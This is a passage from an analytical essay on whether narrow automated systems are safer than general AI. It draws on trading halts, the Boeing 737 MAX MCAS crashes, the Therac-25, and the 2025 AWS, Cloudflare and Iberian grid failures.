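The comparison is limited because the 2025 crash began with real news and prices recovered only part of their losses that day. Some of the fall would probably have happened without automation. Much of the damage also came from the amount of borrowing. The crash is decent evidence that narrow programs can amplify a shock, but it is little evidence about AI, because a liquidation program follows a fixed rule.

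### Do trading halts work?

The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked very well. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software was set to pause trading if a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through. The exchange then held an auction to set a new starting price. Five seconds is too short for most people to understand what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving the programs' buy and sell orders time to build up.

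The pause may get too much credit for the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reported prices for a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to mark those prices as late, and the recovery started soon afterward. The marking began so close to the pause that they could not tell which of the two brought buyers back. The regulators' staff did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

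The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, while the pauses that firms imposed on themselves that day mostly removed buyers from a market where selling continued. Regulators therefore extended the exchange's approach to individual shares. From June 2010, if the price of an S&P 500 share moved 10 percent within five minutes, every American exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. Regulators later replaced this rule with "limit up-limit down", which blocks trades outside a moving price band and halts trading in a share only if its price stays at the edge of the band.

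The new halts caused problems of their own on August 24, 2015. American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China, and many opened late. SEC staff later counted 1,278 halts in 471 securities, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single one. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. With so many shares unopened or halted, traders could not work out what the funds were worth or protect themselves against losses, so they stayed away. Some funds fell several times as far as the shares they held. Each halt followed its rule, but halting one security removed information that traders needed to price others.

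Trading halts can also cause the selling they are supposed to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7 percent. As prices approached a limit, investors had a reason to sell before they lost the chance. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

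In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stopped all American share trading for 15 minutes on four days. Nothing like the one-cent trades of 2010 followed. But on three of those days the market closed down more than 7 percent, presumably because investors had good reasons to sell. Halts therefore seem to work best when the shortage of buyers is temporary and the halt covers all the markets that depend on one another. They also require someone with authority over all of those markets, and no one had that authority over crypto trading in October 2025. Halts do not stop algorithms that learn to collude from keeping a price slightly too high for years, because such a price never triggers a halt.

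## Sensor trust: is a single-purpose system easier to specify and check?

Aviation is one of the best tests of whether narrow systems are easier to specify and check. Before an airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer has to write down what each function must do, work out how it could fail, and convince a regulator that it is safe. Yet a single-purpose function on the Boeing 737 MAX put two nearly new airliners into fatal dives less than five months apart, killing 346 people. On both flights, the software worked much as Boeing's engineers had designed it to, but it was responding to a false reading from one sensor.

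### What MCAS did

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software in the airplane's flight control computers. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian government's final report on the first crash, explains why Boeing added it. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they could make the control column feel too light as the airplane approached a stall, the point at which the wings lose lift. Regulations don't allow this, because a pilot could accidentally pull the nose up too far. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

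MCAS corrected the feel of the controls by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail, so that the nose tended to drop. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was too high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the airplane, and a small vane on each side of the nose measures it.

Each of the 737 MAX's two flight control computers read the vane on its own side of the aircraft. Only one computer ran MCAS on any given flight, and the two took turns. MCAS therefore used one vane at a time, even though the aircraft had a second working vane.

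### Why one sensor seemed enough

In 2012 Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabilizer when it shouldn't. The company rated this failure "major", meaning it could make the airplane harder to control or give the crew more work. The two worse ratings were "hazardous" and "catastrophic".

Only failures rated in the two worst categories required Boeing's engineers to trace which single faults could cause them and to calculate the combined odds. KNKT thinks this analysis could have exposed the dependence on one vane.

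The rating also set how reliable the sensor had to be. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours by the time of the first crash. Each airplane has two vanes, so there was one failure in about a million hours of vane use. The rules allow a major failure up to once in 100,000 hours and a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million. A single vane was therefore about ten times more reliable than required for a major failure, but about ten times less reliable than required for a hazardous one. An estimate based on one failure is very rough, but it shows how much depended on whether the safety analysis rated the failure major or hazardous.

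That word depended on assumptions about pilots, which guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, allowed. Boeing assumed that pilots would notice the unwanted movement and respond within about three seconds by pulling back on the column. They would then use the electric trim switches on their control wheels to move the stabilizer back until they no longer had to pull. If the trouble continued, they would remember the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which cuts power to the stabilizer's motor.

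Boeing's pilots tested an MCAS failure in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the vane failure that could cause it. A bad vane also sets off the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the airspeed and altitude readings wrong on one side of the cockpit. The test pilots dealt with the MCAS failure without any of these other problems.

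### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

Boeing originally let MCAS move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds. The stabilizer has to move further on a slow airplane to have the same effect, because the air pushes less on the tail, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

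Boeing reviewed the hazard rating and left it at "major", reasoning that a failure at high speed was more dangerous and that the high-speed limit had hardly changed. KNKT's report is inconsistent about whether anyone tried the new limit in the simulator. It cites Boeing's statement that pilots had done so and rated the failure as minor, but its own analysis says that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing told the FAA's flight testers about the change but did not update all its safety documents, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about it.

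The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not the total. Pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with their trim switches, but using the switches also reset it. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, by up to another 2.5 degrees. Two activations without correction would be enough to move the stabilizer to its limit. The reset made sense if pilots always trimmed the airplane back to balanced flight, as the designers expected. But a vane stuck on a high reading could keep triggering MCAS as long as pilots flew by hand with the flaps up.

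On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabilizer from moving the nose down. Boeing also disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work when the airplane was about to stall, and a pilot in that situation may well be pulling back. As a result, pulling back, the most natural reaction to a dive, no longer stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down.

Some of Boeing's own engineers asked about these weaknesses, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff that draws on internal emails:

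- In December 2015, one asked whether a single bad vane could fool MCAS or whether "there is some checking that occurs".
- In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong.
- The next day, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could eventually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position.

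Boeing also had a record of a simulator session in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, and Boeing described the result as "catastrophic". A typical response took about four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. The chief project engineer, who approved MCAS, said he had not known about the slow response, the single sensor or the repeated activations.

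### Two crews and a third

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left vane on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the stick shaker started right after takeoff, and MCAS soon began activating. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit as a passenger, told the captain that the airplane was diving. After 12 activations and about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, the captain cut the power to the stabilizer motor. The crew flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker active the whole way.

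The captain reported the airspeed and altitude problems but did not mention the stick shaker or having to cut the power. The next morning, a different crew took off in the same airplane, now operating as Lion Air flight 610. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew could not look it up. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain kept trimming the nose back up, then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming it took. The first officer's corrections were too short. By the end, one of the pilots was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, though regulations bar designs that require more than 75. The airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

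The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had less time. EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) describes how the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019, while the right vane showed about 15. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS moved the stabilizer for nine seconds, and the pilot pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force. MCAS then activated a second time. A third activation had no effect because the crew had cut power to the motor, but they could not move the stabilizer by hand either. About two and a half minutes later, the electric trim was working again, and MCAS activated for the fourth time. The airplane hit the ground within 25 seconds at about 500 knots, killing all 157 people on board.

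Investigators disagree about why the second vane failed. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, says that something, most likely a bird, hit the vane and broke it off, and that EAIB omitted the evidence for this from its report. It also calls EAIB's criticism of the missing documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information about MCAS to every MAX operator four months before the crash. If so, knowing about MCAS was not enough to save this crew. The dispute over the bird matters less here, because MCAS responded the same way to a badly calibrated vane and a broken one.

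### Did MCAS meet its specification?

Boeing specified in detail when MCAS should activate, how far it could move the stabilizer and how it should reset. The software met those requirements on both flights. An unfinished FAA review after the Lion Air crash found no regulatory violations.

But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points to two broader requirements in Boeing's own documents that MCAS did violate. Boeing required that MCAS not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. When a member of Congress asked about this, the chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division accepted that MCAS had contributed to a dive from which the crew could not recover.

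MCAS only partly met its specification. It met the requirements for the software alone, which a tester could check with a computer and a list of inputs, but violated those that covered the software, the vane, the tail and two frightened pilots together. This was still a specification failure, because the detailed design allowed what the broad requirements prohibited, and nobody could have discovered that by testing MCAS on its own.

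The MAX also had an ordinary software mistake. Boeing intended every MAX to display a warning, "AOA DISAGREE", when the two vanes differed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. The delivered software showed the warning only if an airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack display, and only about a fifth of them had. Boeing found the mistake within months, in 2017, decided that it didn't affect safety, and planned to fix it in 2020. Lion Air had not bought the display, so neither its pilots nor its mechanics saw the warning. Narrowness did make checking easy here, since the software plainly didn't meet the requirement, but Boeing didn't think the mistake was urgent.

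### Turkish Airlines 1951

Nearly ten years earlier, a single-purpose system on a 737 had acted on a false reading from a faulty sensor. On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951, an older model of 737, was approaching Amsterdam with 135 people on board. According to the Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report, the plane was at about 1,950 feet when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, suddenly read minus 8 feet. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, relied on that altimeter and reduced power to idle, as pilots do just before touching down.

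The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working. It kept the airplane on course for the runway by raising the nose, which slowed the airplane further. The crew were finishing a checklist, and because they had joined the approach from above, they expected the engines to idle for a while. They didn't notice the speed falling until the stick shaker went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the autothrottle was still on and pulled them back when he let go. The airplane stalled and fell into a field, killing nine people.

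Boeing knew that these altimeters sometimes failed and had judged that pilots would notice in time, and it later made the same judgment about MCAS. Boeing had also developed autothrottle software that compared the two altimeters, but the software did not work on some older airplanes, including the one that crashed. Pilots do usually notice, and faulty altimeters had caused trouble on other flights without a crash, which probably made the assumption look safer than it was.

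### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. At least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who reject Perrow's view that some accidents are inevitable, investigated the case with Clark Turner in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

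The Therac-25 could treat patients with a beam of electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam roughly a hundred times stronger at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that prevented this. AECL removed them from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

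In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software did not check for changes during that time. The operator finished editing before the eight seconds were up, so the screen showed the right treatment but the machine was set up with the strong beam and no target.

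The Therac-25 stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the operator's manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one, because the beam was so intense that it had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The machine often stopped for minor faults, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and it fired again. The patient should have received about 180 rads, but later estimates put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000. Three weeks later the same fault killed another patient at the same hospital. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out how to reproduce the fault, practicing until they could type fast enough to trigger it.

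The earlier Therac-20 had the same software fault, but it hurt nobody because independent interlocks kept the beam off and the fault only blew fuses. The two machines did the same job, so comparing them is unusually close to a controlled experiment for accident research.

AECL's formal safety analysis in 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. After the deaths in Tyler, AECL told hospitals to disable the key that operators used to edit their entries. In January 1987 an unrelated fault overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. A counter with a maximum of 255 rolled over to zero, and the software skipped its check of the turntable whenever the counter was at zero.

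### What tests and proofs would have caught

Yampolskiy's case for narrow tools depends on being able to list their edge cases and test them. Doing so would have caught some of the faults in these accidents.

| | Checking against the written requirements could catch | It would miss |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Moving the stabilizer too far in one activation | A false vane reading; pilots who trim too little |
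| AOA DISAGREE warning | The missing warning | Whether pilots would know what to do about it |
| Turkish 1951 autothrottle | The wrong power setting for a given altimeter reading | A false altimeter reading; a crew who are busy |
| Therac-25 | The editing fault and the counter, if a requirement linked the beam to the turntable | An error message that nobody understands; the decision to remove the interlocks |

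The Therac-25 is the best case for verification. Its two faults were hard to find by ordinary testing because one occurred only when the operator typed quickly and the other only when someone pressed a button at a particular moment. A mathematical proof covers every possible order of events, so an attempt to prove that the strong beam never fires without the target would have failed and exposed both faults. The attempt might have been practical because the machine did so little, at least for the code that controlled the beam.

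MCAS is harder. Suppose that engineers had tried to prove three statements about it:

1. When the vane shows a high angle, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, MCAS moves the stabilizer by no more than 2.5 degrees and then stops until something resets it.
2. MCAS never pushes the nose down unless the airplane really is close to a stall.
3. MCAS never moves the stabilizer by more than 2.5 degrees in total while the vane keeps showing a high angle.

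The first can probably be proved, and it was true on both fatal flights. Passengers care about the second, but it can be proved only by assuming that the vane's reading is correct. A proof can't establish that, because the vane is a physical part that can fail. Writing one only makes somebody state the assumption. This has some value, though a Boeing engineer had already stated it in an email three years before the first crash.

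The third statement is false because it fails on the second activation, and someone could have discovered that without knowing anything about vanes or pilots. This is a point in favor of narrow systems, because a program with so few inputs and only one output is small enough to check completely. But a person still has to think of the right statement to check, and making proofs easier would not help much with that.

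The narrow scope of MCAS may even have discouraged people from examining it. Boeing employees decided in 2013 to describe it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and training. The FAA did not examine it closely, partly because it seemed to be a small modification that would operate only in rare conditions. Reviewers have limited time and reasonably spend it on whatever looks most dangerous, so they can overlook a small function with a lot of authority.

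### Would a broader system have noticed?

Some people might draw the opposite lesson, that MCAS was dangerous because it was so narrow. MITRE's *You Call This Artificial “Intelligence”?*, a collection of AI failures, uses the MAX to show what happens when a machine has no second source of information. Human senses back one another up, so a person may smell smoke before seeing a fire.

Plenty of evidence on board indicated that the vane was wrong. The other vane gave a different reading. On the Ethiopian flight, the faulty reading rose by nearly 40 degrees in three-quarters of a second, a change no airliner could make. The pilots were pulling back hard on the column. After the second activation, a "don't sink" warning sounded and a pull-up warning appeared on the display, while the stabilizer was in a position that pushed the nose down. MCAS used none of this. A system with a general understanding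 of flight might have recognized from this evidence that the vane was wrong and stopped.

A much simpler check would arguably have been enough. Subtracting one vane's reading from the other's is a very narrow task, and the two differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by 59 on the Ethiopian one, far above the 10 degrees that should have triggered the warning. Boeing had already done something similar on the KC-46 military tanker, whose version of MCAS used at least two sensors. That version also moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could turn it off by pulling back on the stick.

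Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so the only safe response to a disagreement is for the system to switch off. That is acceptable for MCAS because the airplane can fly without it. Systems an airplane can't fly without usually have three of each component, so that they can reject one that disagrees with the other two. But sensors can fail together. In November 2008, water froze inside two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, and both stuck at nearly the same angle. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the crew lost control during a test of the low-speed protections. All seven people on board died.

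A comparison catches only the failures that somebody planned for. The best argument for a broader system is that it might catch others. But each of these airplanes already had a broader system, its crew, and the results were mixed. More information helped when somebody had the attention to spare for it. The first Lion Air crew worked out what to do with help from a third pilot who wasn't busy flying. The second crew had much the same information and spent their last minutes looking through a checklist for unreliable airspeed.

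The argument also conflates having more inputs with having more abilities. MCAS needed only more inputs. A function can have one task and still take readings from every sensor on the airplane. The extra inputs make it somewhat harder to test, because they can combine in more ways, but far less so than giving it a general understanding of flight would. These accidents are good evidence against trusting one sensor, but weak evidence for replacing specialized systems with general ones, because nobody has tried a general system on these flights.

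### The redesign

The FAA (2022) listed the use of a single vane, the repeated activations and the power over the stabilizer as the first three safety issues in its review of the MAX. Boeing's new software addresses each of them.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one vane | Both vanes must agree, or MCAS switches off |
| Using the trim switches reset it | It activates once per high reading, and the switches don't reset it |
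| It could overpower the pilots | Pilots can always overcome it with the control column |

The second change, which Aviation Today (2020) quotes from the FAA's summary, makes the third statement above true. Boeing says the changes will prevent what happened on the Lion Air flight from ever happening again, which is probably right for that exact sequence of events. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that the comparison takes place after the flight control computers have processed the readings, so it also catches processing mistakes. MITRE's *Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021) similarly recommends removing single points of failure from AI systems and capping how extreme their outputs can be.

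The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) made changes to the MAX mandatory in November 2020. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the changes include a working disagreement warning. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring and test the vanes, and Boeing revised its manuals and training. The changes to MCAS itself were modest, and nobody had to work out why a huge model had learned the wrong thing, which supports the view that narrow systems are easy to repair.

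After the Lion Air crash, the FAA and Boeing left MCAS in service, although one defense of narrow systems is that people still in control can switch every copy off after the first disaster. They knew that a bad vane could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and they could have grounded the MAX at any time. Instead, they told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure, and the airplanes kept flying while Boeing worked on new software. The Ethiopian flight crashed before the software was ready, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other aviation authority had.

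## Coupling: how small automated components brought down cloud services and a power grid

MCAS could crash only the airplane it was installed on, but some single-purpose components can do harm much further away because thousands of other systems depend on them. In 2025 this happened at two internet companies and on the power grid of Spain and Portugal. All three systems were what Perrow called tightly coupled. The investigations are detailed enough to separate what each component did from what depended on it.

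### The empty address at Amazon Web Services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and software, including DynamoDB, a database that many customers and many of AWS's own services rely on. To reach DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The DNS entry changes often because it points to a large fleet of load balancers, machines that distribute incoming requests.

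AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two programs that keep these records current. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use. The DNS Enactor applies the plan to the address records. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations, so the others can keep working if one fails.

Late on October 19, 2025, two of the copies in the Northern Virginia region interfered with each other:

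1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, began to apply it, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another copy quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow copy finally reached DynamoDB's main address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It didn't check the plan's age again.
4. The fast copy then ran a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one the slow copy had just put into use.

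This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The fault could occur only with two Enactors working at once, so the backup copies meant to protect the service also made this failure possible.

The address disappeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers found the problem within an hour and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 that afternoon.

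| Time (Pacific) | What was failing |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m.–2:40 a.m. | New connections to DynamoDB |
| 2:25–5:28 a.m. | The program that manages AWS's physical servers, which is overloaded |
| 5:28–10:36 a.m. | Network connections for newly started virtual servers |
| 5:30 a.m.–2:09 p.m. | Some customers' load balancers |

The server-management program holds a "lease" on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. The check needs the DynamoDB database, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted the machines that ran the program.

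By then, a backlog of network settings had built up, and some new virtual servers went into service before they could communicate properly. Another automatic system, which checks the health of load balancers, wrongly marked working equipment as broken. It kept taking equipment out of service and putting it back until engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

Some effects reached beyond the region. For about an hour and a half, customers worldwide could not log in to Redshift, a data-analysis service, with one type of credential, because a defect made the service look up user groups in Northern Virginia.

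### The doubled file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing its "features", the traits of a request used to calculate the score. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare rebuilds the file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network.

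On November 18, 2025, according to Cloudflare (2025), staff changed the permissions on the database behind the feature file. The change, meant to improve security, let users see a second set of tables underneath the ones they normally used. The program that built the file requested a list of columns without specifying which set of tables to use, so it began to receive duplicates, and the file doubled in size.

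The software that read the file had a limit of 200 features because it reserved a fixed amount of memory for them. The model normally used about 60, and Cloudflare doesn't explain how doubling that number could exceed 200. When the file exceeded the limit, the software stopped with an error it had no code to handle, and visitors got error pages instead of websites. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, found that within minutes a significant percentage of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracks were returning errors.

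The cause was hard to find because Cloudflare was updating the database gradually. Every five minutes, the network received a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database had handled the request. The network therefore kept failing and recovering, which made engineers suspect an attack. At 14:30 UTC, three hours after the first errors, they restored most traffic by sending out an earlier version of the file.

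Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept traffic moving when it received the same file but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that blocked suspected bots turned away many real visitors, but those that didn't use the scores were unaffected.

### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and mainland Portugal lost all power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the outage affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. At least eight people may have died from related causes, such as candle fires and generator fumes. The trade site Digital Substation gives the lost load as 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal.

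ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel's two leaders came from operators that the blackout had not affected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarizes the panel's conclusion that many factors interacted to cause a fast rise in voltage, which disconnected one power plant after another.

Voltage on a grid depends partly on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish plants were absorbing reactive power that day, which helped hold the voltage down. Each plant also had overvoltage relays, whose only function is to disconnect equipment when the voltage could damage it. But a disconnected plant no longer absorbs reactive power, so the voltage rises for its neighbors,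 and their relays may disconnect them too.

In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to oscillate across the grid. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and switching on more transmission lines, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). Both measures reduced the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

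The collapse itself took less than 90 seconds. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine describe the main events, and Digital Substation gives the final time.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW and absorb less reactive power |
| 12:32:57 | A relay disconnects a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW |
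| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic systems begin cutting off customers |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects |
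| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The 500 MW reduction mattered because Spanish rules required renewable plants to keep their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Cutting their output therefore automatically reduced the reactive power they absorbed.

Spain's operators could have absorbed more reactive power with shunt reactors, which are large coils made for this purpose. But they switched the reactors by hand, and only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage drop. Albustami and Taha's *The Iberian Blackout* cites the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

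The relays generally followed their settings, but ENTSO-E found that many of those settings broke the rules or didn't suit the needs of the grid. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that didn't comply with requirements. Some relays acted instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spain's 400-kilovolt lines could sometimes run at up to 435 kilovolts, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. Each relay protected its own equipment, and none of the many organizations involved had adequately specified what hundreds of relays should do together.

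The automatic system that disconnected customers also met its requirements, but its designers had built it for a shortage of generation. In a shortage, disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. When the problem is high voltage, it can raise the voltage further because it leaves the lines even more lightly loaded.

### What set the scale of the loss

The first relay near Granada cut off 355 MW, about 1.4 percent of Spain's load. The blackout cut off almost 90 times as much across Spain and Portugal. The relay's task doesn't explain the difference, since disconnecting one transformer is normally a local problem.

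Earlier events on the same grid support this. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that overvoltage protection had often disconnected plants and customers in Spain before, without a national blackout. EPRI is an American research institute, and two large Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. The companies have an interest in blaming the grid's operator instead of its power plants, but that is little reason to doubt the earlier disconnections.

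The relay's place in the network therefore mattered far more than its task. But a map of the connections would not have been enough to predict the loss, because the same connections existed on all the days when little went wrong. An analyst would also have needed to know how close the other relays were to their limits. The voltage on the main grid could be misleading, because relays usually measure the voltage inside a plant or on a local network. Just before the first disconnection, the main-grid voltage near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal European range.

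Albustami and Taha designed a method for making this kind of prediction. It calculates how much an event, such as the loss of a plant, would raise the voltage at each relay, and which relays would then act. In simulations, including one of a grid with 2,000 connection points, it flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the time the relays take to act. This is encouraging for the connections view, but they designed the method after the blackout, and it needs information about relays and small solar installations that Spain's operators often lacked.

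At AWS, writing an address record would have been just as simple a task for a database that nobody used. The harm closely tracked which systems depended on DynamoDB. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy because they didn't need it, while new ones could not start. Customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. About four-fifths of the disruption came after engineers had restored the missing addresses, so the systems around the Enactor accounted for most of the disruption's length.

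Cloudflare's case is less clear-cut. The file reached every machine, which explains why so many websites had trouble at once. But the older software received the same file and kept carrying traffic, so the severity of the harm also depended on how the software reading the file handled bad input.

The management view has good evidence here too. Cloudflare could have tested configuration files as carefully as it tested software. Spain's grid operator had several warnings. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before and another replaced it overnight, but the operator decided that morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. According to EPRI, fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025.

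But good management at one company doesn't protect it from another company's fault. Many of the websites that relied on Cloudflare went offline even though nothing was wrong with them. Their owners could have paid for a second supplier, as some AWS customers paid for copies in another region, but that is expensive, and the second supplier can fail too.

### Gradual changes and old settings

Before November 2025, Cloudflare released new software in stages, first to its own employees and then to a growing share of customers, and reversed the release automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached the whole network within seconds. On December 5, another configuration change broke 28 percent of the applications behind Cloudflare for about 25 minutes.

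Cloudflare then began to release most configuration changes in stages as well. In *Code Orange* (2026), the company predicts that a repeat of the November fault would affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. The prediction is plausible, but it comes from the company that made the repairs.

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic) describes a new program meant to remove blocks of internet addresses at customers' request. A badly formed request returned every customer's blocks instead of only those awaiting removal, and the program began to delete them all. Because it worked through the list gradually, an engineer was able to stop it after 50 minutes. By then it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, and the rest stayed online.

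Going slowly clearly limited the loss. But the staged checks for this system were not yet ready, so a person stopped the program, and full recovery took another four hours. The program was part of Cloudflare's effort to prevent outages, because it replaced a risky manual task.

Staged release works best when a new change causes trouble soon after it is deployed. It would probably not have caught the AWS fault, which went unnoticed until two Enactors happened to interfere with each other. It also delays urgent changes, such as updates that defend against a new kind of attack.

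The evidence is stronger for falling back on the last good configuration, because engineers ended the November outage that way, and a program could have done it in seconds. For most websites, a slightly outdated bot filter is much better than an error page. Cloudflare's software now keeps the old file if it can't read the new one, and if there is no old file, it lets traffic through without reliable bot scores.

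AWS might also have avoided its outage if a check had stopped the Enactor from leaving DynamoDB without an address. Even the outdated plan probably listed some load balancers that still worked. After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactor worldwide and said it would add protections against incorrect plans before turning either back on.

Operators can't revert a power grid to an earlier version once its plants have disconnected. They have to restart some plants without outside power and build up the network piece by piece, or bring in power from a neighboring grid. In Spain, several attempts to restart regions without outside power failed.

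### Spare margin

For a grid, the better remedy is to keep a wider margin between normal operation and disconnection. The expert panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the blackout. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have been enough, because Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of sync with the rest of Europe's grid.

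The panel recommended that Spain keep its main lines between 380 and 420 kilovolts, switch shunt reactors automatically, and have power plants respond to voltage wherever possible. These recommendations are voluntary. The evidence for them comes from models, though these are based on detailed records of a real collapse.

Cloudflare's limit of 200 features was more than three times what the model normally used, but an unexpected file still exceeded it. How a system responds at its limit matters as much as how much margin the limit leaves. At Knight Capital, a limit that rejected excess orders would have prevented most of the losses. Cloudflare's software stopped serving websites when it reached its limit, so duplicate rows that were otherwise harmless caused an outage.

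### The failures that automation prevents

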